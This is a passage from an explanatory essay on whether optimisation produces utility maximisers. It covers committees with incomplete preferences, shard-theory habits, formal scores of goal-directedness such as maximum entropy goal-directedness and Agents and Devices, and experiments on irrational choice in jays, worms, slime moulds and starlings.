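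A single maximiser that loses utility whenever it switches can also imitate John and David. If mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and every swap subtracts 1, then the maximiser, like the committee, will only swap from mushroom to pepperoni.

Payments would distinguish John and David from a maximiser with a switching cost. Suppose each of them receives any payment in full and values a dollar at one unit of utility. They need $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, to make up for John's loss, and $2 to swap back, to make up for David's, so they need $3 for the round trip. They agree about mushroom and pepperoni, so they would pay $1 to switch to the one they prefer and need $1 to switch back, a net payment of zero. The maximiser with a switching cost needs $2 for either round trip.

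### Wentworth's doubts about committees

By 2023, Wentworth no longer thought that such committees waste nothing. Nate Soares had persuaded him that the members could do better by making a contract, as Soares recounts in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes block the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni. John could stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy if David stopped vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

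The terms have to reflect how often each swap comes up. Suppose that over many evenings John and David expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, they would expect 20 fewer anchovy pizzas, which is bad for David. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and a single coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 20 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni, which they both prefer.

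After the toss, a single utility function describes the committee. If David gives up his veto, the order is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, the order is the same except that pepperoni and anchovy count as equal. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They say their argument isn't fully rigorous. It assumes that the members expect the same offers and that they reach a bargain. It also treats them as short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they write the contract.

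Thornley replied that an agent following the Caprice Rule gets the same benefit without completing its preferences. If it knows that the swap to anchovy leads to a swap to pepperoni, it won't settle for mushroom. If it doesn't know, it never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan for the future without knowing which offers will come, and that small decision trees are a poor model of real environments. Thornley thought adding probabilities to the tree would deal with this. But he agreed that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted system, and that training might make this hard to avoid.

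The contract also has to be binding, because David is better off breaking his promise once he and John have swapped mushroom for anchovy. A market with enforceable contracts may therefore come to resemble a single maximiser, while a group whose members can't trust each other may still make choices that depend on where it started. The same applies to one mind with competing drives, if nothing enforces bargains between them.

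### Habits that worked

Selection keeps whatever scored well, which may be a collection of habits. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous DragonGod argues that intelligent systems are best described as carrying out computations that correlated with past success. The post generalises shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how learning systems acquire values. In shard theory, values are influences on decisions. Certain contexts activate them, and rewards strengthen or weaken them. The system doesn't have to represent the reward or aim at it.

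For example, a hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines between floors, and its makers train it on the number of deliveries per shift. During training, visitors crowd the main lift every morning, so the robot learns to use the service lift in the morning and the main lift in the afternoon. It learns a few hundred other habits in the same way. Then the hospital moves visiting hours to the afternoon. A robot that chose whichever route gave the most deliveries would see the queues and change lifts, but this one joins the queue for the main lift every afternoon until further training weakens the habit.

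DragonGod's main evidence is that evolution selected mammals for passing on their genes, but they came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. Other writers could read this as showing that mammals have goals, just not the goal of passing on their genes. The evidence therefore counts more strongly against the idea that a system pursues what it was selected for than against the idea that it pursues goals at all. DragonGod calls the post low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with further training.

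One reply is that a goal may still be the best summary of many habits. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 of the hospital robot's choices among four actions. Describing the robot's habits takes 3,000 bits, while describing a route planner with the goal of making deliveries takes 500. Each choice the planner gets wrong adds 12 bits, 10 to identify the choice and 2 to give the actual action. If the planner gets 30 choices wrong, its description takes 860 bits in total, far fewer than the habits. If it gets 300 wrong, the total is 4,100 bits, and the habits are the better description.

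The errors may also be concentrated in the situations that matter most. A planner that predicts 97% of the robot's choices on ordinary days might predict very few after the change in visiting hours. The engineer could then sensibly use the goal model to predict the robot's normal operation and the habits to predict what it will do after a change.

A commenter on DragonGod's post took a middle position, predicting that the AI agents people eventually build will have goals, but in the form of influences that contexts activate. The commenter expected these agents to tend to stop the influences from interfering with each other, at least where they care a lot about the result. But they won't want to become utility maximisers in every situation, because the changes this requires would conflict with their present preferences. Turner similarly compares utility to a measuring stick. Somebody who cares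 about both dogs and diamonds can use it to avoid plans that waste resources, without adopting one utility function for every context.

On this view, the expected-utility model should work best where waste seriously harms performance and the system has had time to detect it. The hospital robot might plan its battery use almost perfectly, because a flat battery ends its shift, but still choose lifts by habit.

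Other commenters argued that systems without a fixed goal could still build a system that has one. One suggested putting a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a set goal and carries out the best. DragonGod had answered a similar point by saying that people know how to produce sophisticated intelligence only through processes like training, which don't produce utility maximisers. The commenter who suggested the loop thought that people, or AI systems themselves, might become able to build a utility maximiser within a few years. The expected-utility model would then fit the new system better, but its fit to the system that built it wouldn't improve.

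### Observations that would favour each rival

These tests compare each model with a single utility function over prizes or results. The observer has to specify those outcomes before the test, since a function over histories can fit any answer. She also needs several copies of the system or a way to reset it.

| Model | What the observer does | What a single utility function predicts | What the rival predicts |
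|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences | Finds two options that copies choose between in both directions, and adds a small bonus to one | Every copy takes the option with the bonus | Copies still choose both |
| Committee | Gives copies different starting points and the same set of available options | All copies reach an equally good result | Copies get stuck at different results |
| Habits triggered by context | Changes a cue that accompanied success in training, but not what the actions lead to | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes with the cue |

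In the bonus test, copies might keep choosing both options because they can't detect the bonus, or because they choose partly at random. The observer should check that they reliably take an option with the bonus over the same option without it. She should also run many trials to detect the slight shift towards the option with the bonus that a noisy maximiser would show. In the committee test, she should measure round-trip payments to rule out an ordinary switching cost. In the cue test, the system must be able to see that the consequences haven't changed. Otherwise, a maximiser might reasonably treat the new cue as evidence that they have.

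A change in wording is a harder case. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that giving up completeness allows a rational person's choice to depend on how the options are described. If relabelling the egg and the album changes which one the woman takes, she might have a preferential gap or a habit of responding to certain words. To find out which, the observer could use the favoured wording for the egg minus a dollar and offer it alongside the plain egg. If the woman understands both descriptions and still takes the egg minus a dollar, a habit of responding to the wording can explain her choice, but a preferential gap can't, because she prefers the plain egg.

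## How to score a utility function as a predictor

Tests like these require a way to decide which model predicted best. The criterion can't be what each observer finds convenient, or Shah's relatives would be right to attribute goals to their laptops. Several researchers have proposed scores that anyone can calculate from a system's behaviour. Whoever calculates one must first decide what the goals can be about, how a system with goals makes mistakes, and which rival model to compare it with.

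### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In its example, a mouse in the middle of a small grid can tell whether the cheese is to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score measures how much better we predict the mouse by assuming that it wants cheese than by guessing at random.

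A model of a mouse that wants cheese has to allow for mistakes, since otherwise a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of models, one for each average utility that the mouse could achieve. Each model is the most random policy that achieves that average, so it assumes only what the mouse wants and how well the mouse does.

Let cheese have a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. For a single choice, the most random policies take action d with probability

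P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′)),

where U(d) is the expected utility of d and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures how reliably the mouse gets what it wants. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The model goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69 (all logarithms here are natural). The expected utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

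A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did. A model that was certain and right scores 0, and less confident predictions score below 0. The best model of this mouse averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess, which gives each direction a probability of one half, averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese.

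| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | Best model's average | Uniform guess | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | log 2 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

With several decisions, the calculation adds up the differences for all of them and keeps the model with the highest total.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. The first is that it doesn't change if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number except zero. This matters because U and 2U describe the same preferences. If we fixed β at 1 instead of choosing the best value, the model's average for a mouse that always finds the cheese would be −0.13 with U and −0.018 with 2U, so the mouse would seem to want cheese more with 2U.

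The second property is that the score always lies between zero and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options. Choosing uniformly at random gives the minimum, and always taking a uniquely best action gives the maximum. For ten choices among four actions, the maximum is 10 × log 4, or about 13.9 nats, so we shouldn't compare raw scores from tasks of different sizes. Third, a system scores zero for any utility function whose value it can't affect, because all its policies then have the same expected utility and the most random of them is the uniform guess.

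The first property holds for multiplication by negative numbers, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting it, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

### When nobody knows the goal

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues extend the score to this case by calculating it for every utility function in some class and taking the highest result. If the class contains every function of whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three cases to try: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care.

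The score depends heavily on which class of utility functions is allowed. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class then includes Shah's trivial utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using functions of other variables, such as the mouse's position. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. Leaving out the variable that the system's goal depends on can make the score misleadingly low. They conclude that the score measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a particular set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

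One theorem makes it easier to choose the variables. Suppose a system can affect next week only through its effect on tomorrow. If we allow every utility function over tomorrow and every utility function over next week, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. The proof assigns each possible tomorrow the average utility of the weeks that would follow it. An observer therefore doesn't have to trace an action's consequences indefinitely to find evidence of a goal.

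The score also doesn't account for the length of the utility function. Suppose it takes 50 more bits to describe the goal of wanting cheese than to say that the mouse tosses a coin. Using the goal to predict the 80% mouse saves 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per choice, so an observer would need about 180 choices to make up the extra 50 bits. With a perfect mouse, the saving is one bit per choice, so 50 choices would be enough. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative to excluding the system's actions.

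### The experiments near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The goal is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10, and any other square −1. They calculated one score for this reward function and another for the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

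One experiment made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four, and scored the best policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the true reward | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Score for the best function found | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows, because more policies do well by chance, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. The second score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. So the utility function that predicts best need not be the one the designers optimised for, even when the policy is optimal.

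With one goal square, the best function found scores lower than the true reward. A complete search through a class that included the true reward would find a function that scores at least as high as the true reward. But this search can stop at a function that is only better than its neighbours, so the score it finds is a lower bound on the best score in the class.

In the other experiment, the agent followed a good policy but made random moves at a rate that the researchers varied. The scores for the true reward and the best function found both fell towards zero as the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Even at a rate of 0.1, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best function scored 26.1. This is probably because the model assumes a different kind of mistake. With β = 1, a mistake that loses 10 points is assumed to be about 8,000 times less likely than one that loses 1 point, whereas an agent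 that moves at random is as likely to make either. A utility function chosen to fit the behaviour can assign similar losses to both mistakes. A low score can therefore mean that we have misunderstood how a system fails, even if we are right about its goal.

### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier proposed a method that includes a rival model from the start. They calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which they describe by the function it optimises, as opposed to a device, which they describe by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. The observer begins by giving each a probability of one half. After seeing the behaviour,

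P(agent) = G / (G + D),

where G is the average probability that the agent models gave to the observed actions, D is the same for the device models, and each average uses weights that the observer assigns beforehand.

Their test system is a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it, which can be one of six things, and on which of four moves it made last. This gives 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) possible rules for choosing moves, including one that follows walls. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes a best action with some fixed probability, and the observer initially considers every value of that probability equally likely.

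Suppose the triangle is already heading east and moves another ten cells east. The red balloon is further along the same row, and the other three balloons are behind the triangle. The device models learn from each move, and give the ten moves probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, which multiply to about 0.0035. The models of an agent whose goal is the red balloon give them 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so it contributes a quarter of this, which is 1/44, or about 0.023. The other goals contribute almost nothing, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 87%. If the red balloon had also been behind the triangle, every move would have been a mistake for every goal, and the probability would have been less than 0.1%.

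Orseau and colleagues report that their method classified some behaviours in the grid as those of agents and others as those of devices. The method can also give the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching goals at step t. It still classified a triangle that switched goals as an agent, provided the switches were rare.

The two methods can disagree about the same system. An agent that makes random moves near a cliff fits Orseau and colleagues' model of mistakes well and MacDermott and colleagues' model badly. Orseau and colleagues' probability approaches 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates, but MacDermott and colleagues' score measures degree, so the 80% mouse scores 0.19 per choice however long we watch it.

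Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for a measure that is easier to compute. Their score for a policy is the probability of getting it by optimising a randomly chosen reward function, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. A stricter version uses reward functions that reward only a few states. They train a classifier to estimate the ratio. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less often.

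They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal based either on every token (a word or part of a word) or on one random token per example. A classifier that read the model's internal activations could tell the two kinds of training apart, though imperfectly, even after fine-tuning on different problems. This result is evidence about how sparse the training signal was. It would be evidence of goals only if sparse training makes language models pursue goals, which the experiment didn't test.

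### Beating a better rival than chance

MacDermott and colleagues' score compares a goal model's predictions only with a uniform guess, which is a weak baseline. Suppose a robot in an open warehouse always moves north. It gets the maximum score of log 4, or 1.39 nats, per move for the goal of reaching the north side as soon as possible, but the rule "always move north" predicts its moves just as well. Fernandez requires a goal model to predict better than mechanistic ones, and this score alone can't show whether it does.

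We could repair this by subtracting the score of the best mechanistic model instead of the score of a uniform guess. The robot's advantage would then fall from 1.39 nats to zero. But the result would depend on which mechanistic models we had thought of. Orseau and colleagues' method has the same problem. In the triangle example, suppose the observer gives a tenth of the devices' prior weight to the rule "repeat the last move". That rule predicts all ten moves with certainty, so D rises from 0.0035 to about 0.103, and the probability that the triangle is an agent drops from 87% to 18%.

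The best reply is to look for situations where the models make different predictions. If somebody moves the red balloon to the north and the triangle turns towards it, the rule "repeat the last move" has failed. None of the other device rules takes account of a distant balloon, so they can't reliably predict the turn either. An observer who has considered only a few rival models could still be wrong, as in any science, but she can state which of them predicted less well than the goal model.

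### The choice of programming language

Fernandez's definition covers every possible program, so it doesn't depend on which rivals we have thought of. But differences smaller than a certain constant don't count under it, and that constant depends on the programming language and can be larger than the difference we care about. The goal model for the charging robot was 43 bits shorter than a table of its moves, but in a language where the route planner takes 300 bits instead of 150, the table would be 107 bits shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the constant has no upper limit, so somebody could design a language in which their favourite explanation is the single character 0.

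The choice of description language matters most when the rule-based and goal-based descriptions of a system are about equally long. Orseau and colleagues give the example of Dennett's thermostat, which can be described by a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") or a goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). A small change of language could make either one shorter. They contrast this with the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanistic description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so no ordinary language would make the list the shorter description.

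A utility function also scores better when there is more behaviour to describe. If we have to describe many warehouse robots, each with its own charging point, even a 2,000-bit planner has saved more bits than it takes to describe by the eleventh robot.

That reply works against tables but not against mechanistic programs in general, because a program that contains a planner and a goal is itself a mechanistic program. Orseau and colleagues point out that if devices can be any program, one of them contains an interpreter that can run every agent model. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that interpreter to the agent's own description. The goal model's lead therefore stops growing, and because the interpreter's length depends on the language, no amount of data can make the lead large enough to outweigh the constant.

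Fernandez can answer that he takes the shortest program of all and checks whether it works by modelling the system as a maximiser, rather than comparing two separate lists of programs. If every short program that predicts the robots contains something that searches for routes to a goal, the definition gives a clear result in any ordinary programming language. But somebody then has to decide which programs count as modelling a maximiser, because that can't be determined from their length in bits.

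Another option is to penalise programs that take a long time to run, which would stop a device from imitating agents with so little penalty. Orseau and colleagues found that almost everything might then look like an agent, because their agent models incur no penalty for planning, which is part of the definition of an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each utility function twice, which is a handicap that the observer chooses.

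*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2021) uses description length differently. It shows that we can turn any utility function, even a useless one, into a code that gives shorter descriptions to better states of the world. If the code gives short descriptions to worlds containing a finished house, a builder who turns lumber into a house shortens the description of the world. This doesn't show that the utility function gives a short description of the builder's behaviour.

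### One policy, several goals

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't separate a system's goals from the way it pursues them just by preferring the simplest explanation. They treat a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, combined with a planner, which contains all her biases and mistakes. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and the observer sees only the policy.

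Suppose a chess player often loses her queen. She may want to win but overlook threats. She may want to lose but irrationally always pick the move she calculates is worst for losing. She may want nothing and play these moves out of habit, or she may want to make exactly these moves for their own sake. With a suitable planner, each account produces the same policy. Any reward function fits any policy if we can choose the planner freely, since one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

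We might hope that the first account is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, in two steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running the planner. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no combination can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. The accounts on which she wants nothing, or wants to make exactly these moves, consist of the policy and a short extra instruction. They are therefore among the shortest combinations possible.

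They expect the sensible account to be longer because it also has to specify which of her moves are mistakes, which the policy doesn't record. The account on which she wants to lose is about as long as the sensible one, because it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner. Watching her in more situations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her entire policy. They add that someone trying to serve her interests without knowing her reward function can't rule out doing at least half as badly as possible.

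If the goal is only to predict behaviour, the choice between these accounts doesn't matter, because they all give the same policy and so predict the same moves. Fernandez asks whether one kind of planner, which picks actions for their expected consequences, gives a good model. Fixing the planner removes most of the freedom that the proof relies on. MacDermott and colleagues also fix the planner, apart from the value of β. Their score still can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that hates cheese and systematically picks what it hates, but requiring β to be positive rules out the second.

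Armstrong and Mindermann would call that requirement a normative assumption, an assumption about goals or planners that we can't get from observation. They accept that people make such assumptions successfully, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The choice of assumption starts to matter when the planner changes. If developers train a system to plan better, a system that wanted to win but missed threats will win more often, while one that wanted to lose may start losing on purpose. The developers can't use a record of the old policy to work out which to expect.

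The same difficulty affects beliefs. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that we can't recover both a system's goals and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home might have Ben's utilities and think there is a 60% chance of rain, or have Ann's utilities and think there is a 40% chance.

If we know the goals, however, we can sometimes work out the beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose well under many changes to their environment. An observer who knows such an agent's utility function can vary the probabilities it faces, note where it switches actions, and reconstruct a causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. For example, Ann leaves her umbrella at home when she thinks dry weather is more likely than not. If she does so only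 when the forecast gives at least a 70% chance of dry weather, she must treat a 70% forecast as an even chance.

### The objection that no score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve a mouse whose choices make no difference, either because the grid contains no cheese or because the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. Wandering at random is then as good as any other strategy, and they object that every behaviour would be equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero in these cases. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence, because a mouse that can't affect whether it gets cheese gives us no evidence about whether it wants any. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the property MacDermott and colleagues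 proved may deal with such cases, though they think this depends on how we formalise the situation.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. We can add another condition to any goal and get a more specific goal that fits the same behaviour.

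An experimenter can distinguish many of these goals by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. She can't test every condition, but she only needs to test those that would change the predictions she cares about. These tests go beyond MacDermott and colleagues' score, which measures prediction only in the situations the system actually encounters. As they note, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the grid.

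Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each respond to what the other does. The usual causal diagram would then contain a loop, and modelling what each mouse thinks the other will do soon takes too much computation. One can limit this problem by recording how the second mouse behaves, treating it as part of the environment, and scoring only the first. This works as long as the second mouse doesn't change its behaviour in response to something the first hasn't done before.

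Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they allow that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function, so a classifier can fail on raw weights even when the task is easy to identify by running the network. The experiment is therefore a reason to be cautious about inferring goals from weights, but it doesn't count against measuring them from behaviour.

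Rajcic and Søgaard's main conclusion is that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, not a property of the system alone. Orseau and colleagues would agree, since they call their definition of agency relative. But a relation can still be a matter of fact. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but two people who measure it against the track should get the same answer. Similarly, two observers who use the same utility function, model of mistakes and rival should give the 80% mouse a score of 0.19, even if one of them knows far more about mice. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such scores as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

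## Whether selection produces utility maximisers: evidence from animals, people and markets

Evolution has been optimising animals for hundreds of millions of years, so their choices are a good test of whether selection produces behaviour that fits a utility function. Biologists have reported violations of rational choice in starlings, hummingbirds, amoebas and honeybees. These findings contradict a natural expectation, described in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017), that organisms shaped by selection should choose rationally because selection and rational choice both maximise something.

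Experimenters mostly look for intransitive choices and for preferences that change when a worse option appears. If a diner prefers soup to salad, adding stale bread to the menu shouldn't make her order the salad. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. A weaker requirement, regularity, is that adding an option shouldn't make a chooser pick an existing option more often. Even a maximiser that makes random errors in judging each option should satisfy regularity, so a violation is hard to dismiss as noise.

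### Jays, raisins and worms

In the autumn of 1997, a biologist in Algonquin Provincial Park, Ontario, let twelve wild gray jays choose between two wire-mesh tubes containing raisins. Gray jays hide food in trees and live on it through the winter. Each tube held one raisin 28 cm inside, two raisins at 42 cm or three at 56 cm, and going further in presumably felt more dangerous. Each bird made 50 choices for each pair of options.

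| Pair | Average share of choices for the nearer option | Birds that took the nearer option more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% | 12 of 12 |
| Two raisins or three | 82% | 12 of 12 |
| One raisin or three | 48% | 6 of 12 |

If each option had a fixed value for the birds, and they made errors of the kind in MacDermott and colleagues' model, the odds from the first two pairs would multiply. The birds would then favour one raisin over three by about 11 to 1, choosing the single raisin about 92% of the time. No bird actually chose it more than 60% of the time.

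These choices are intransitive, but they don't form a loop like the taxi passenger's, because on average the birds had no clear preference in the last pair. Three of the twelve birds favoured the three raisins, but with that many birds tested, a few such results could easily be chance. A simple rule fits the whole table: the more extra raisins the further option offers, the more likely the bird is to choose it. One extra raisin was usually too few, and two were enough about half the time. A bird following this rule doesn't need to assign a value to any single option.

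Worms provide a clearer example of circular preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a loop even if each member's preferences are consistent. If a third of the worms rank three smells ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The researchers ruled out this explanation and traced the behaviour to effects within single sensory neurons. But they found the loop by screening many combinations of smells and then adjusting the doses, so the result shows that selection can leave a loop in place, but not how often worms encounter one in the soil.

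### A decoy for a slime mould

Comparing options with each other might be a side effect of how brains work. *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (Latty and Beekman, 2010) tests this idea on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no nervous system. Bright light damages the slime mould, so it must weigh food quality against exposure.

National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes an experiment in which Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds a food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and a food with 5% oatmeal under a bright light. The moulds chose each about equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a third food, with 1% oatmeal, in the dark. Few moulds chose it, but its addition raised the share choosing the 3% food from about half to about 80%, which violates regularity, and left about 20% choosing the 5% food. However,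 the moulds' choices between pairs of foods were transitive, so an observer who tested only pairs would have concluded that a utility function fitted them well.

The mould's body suggests how this could happen. Each part of the cell pulses, faster when it touches food and slower in the light, and also responds to the pulsing of neighbouring parts. These pulses together determine how the cell moves, so contact with one food can affect how it responds to another. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, conclude that organisms in general compare options instead of giving each an absolute value. That may be too broad, since colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a new nest are in some situations unaffected by a decoy of this kind, according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*.

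### Hunger as a hidden part of the outcome

A woman might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. We wouldn't call her preferences intransitive, because her hunger changed between choices. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to explain a problem with animal experiments. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by eating, and different options leave it in different states.

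The researchers tested the idea on European starlings. The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Both options gave 0.5 units of food per second of waiting. They then added one of two decoys, each giving 0.25 units per second of waiting. The decoys differed in their overall rate of food because a 60-second gap separated the trials. With the gap included, five units after 20 seconds works out at 5/80, or 0.063 units per second, while one unit after 4 seconds works out at 1/64, or 0.016.

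The researchers first gave the birds extra food in place of the decoys, matching the amount each decoy would have provided. The starlings preferred the larger, later meal more strongly when they had eaten less. Six other birds then trained with the real decoys, and their preferences shifted in the same direction, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). When the researchers used extra food to equalise intake in a third group of six, they found no difference in preference between the decoys (p = 0.68). Within each treatment, the decoy's presence at the moment of choice also made no significant difference.

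Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect, but the design addresses a recurring problem in this debate. An observer who can appeal to an animal's "condition" after the fact can explain any choice, much as one can with Shah's construction. Schuck-Paim and colleagues named the relevant condition in advance, changed it directly, and predicted when the decoy effect would disappear.

They suggest that hunger may also explain an earlier result with gray jays. Birds that had collected about 25 raisins took greater risks for a large reward than birds that had collected about 62, and the birds with fewer raisins had more to gain. But when later researchers added to jays' hoards, the birds tended to accept more danger for food, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

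The size of the hoard is also unlikely to explain the intransitive choices in the tubes. The experimenter used all six possible orders of the three tests, with two birds for each order. If the order didn't change how many raisins a bird took, birds would on average have collected about the same number by the middle of each test. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that an animal's condition explains every inconsistency in its choices.

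### Foods that may not wait

An animal's best choice can also depend on what it expects to find next. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result requires only that the options available now are a guide to those available soon, and that at least one of them takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

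A simplified example shows how this can produce a complete loop. Suppose that once an hour a bird finds two of the foods below. A food it isn't eating disappears after the time shown.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If the bird finds A and B, it should eat A first. B will still be there two minutes later, so the bird gets 8 units, whereas starting with B would give it only 6. If it finds B and C, it can eat only one, because the other will be gone before it finishes, so it should take B. If it finds A and C, it can again eat only one, so it should take C. An observer who records what the bird takes first will see it choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

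A utility function over energy per hour predicts all three of the bird's choices, but no utility function over the foods themselves does. The loop in those choices doesn't make the bird easy to exploit, because if somebody guaranteed that it would get only the food it picked, it would choose B over A and the loop would disappear.

An option can also affect an animal's choices without the animal taking it. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, show that an available option can act as insurance against a run of bad luck. For example, a bird that knows of a rich but dangerous feeding place can risk feeding at a poorer, safer one today, because it can catch up at the rich one tomorrow if it has to. Without the rich place, it may need to build up reserves now.

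These models show that an animal with intransitive choices may still maximise fitness, but they don't show that any particular animal does. The biologist who tested the jays built a similar model, in which an animal that makes some errors can do best with intransitive preferences, but did not claim that it explained the birds' behaviour. Alternatively, the jays may follow a rule that works well in the wild but badly in a wire tube. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may perform equally well where an animal evolved and very differently in a laboratory. Selection can't favour one of these rules over another until the animal's surroundings change.

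### Where a ranking does fit

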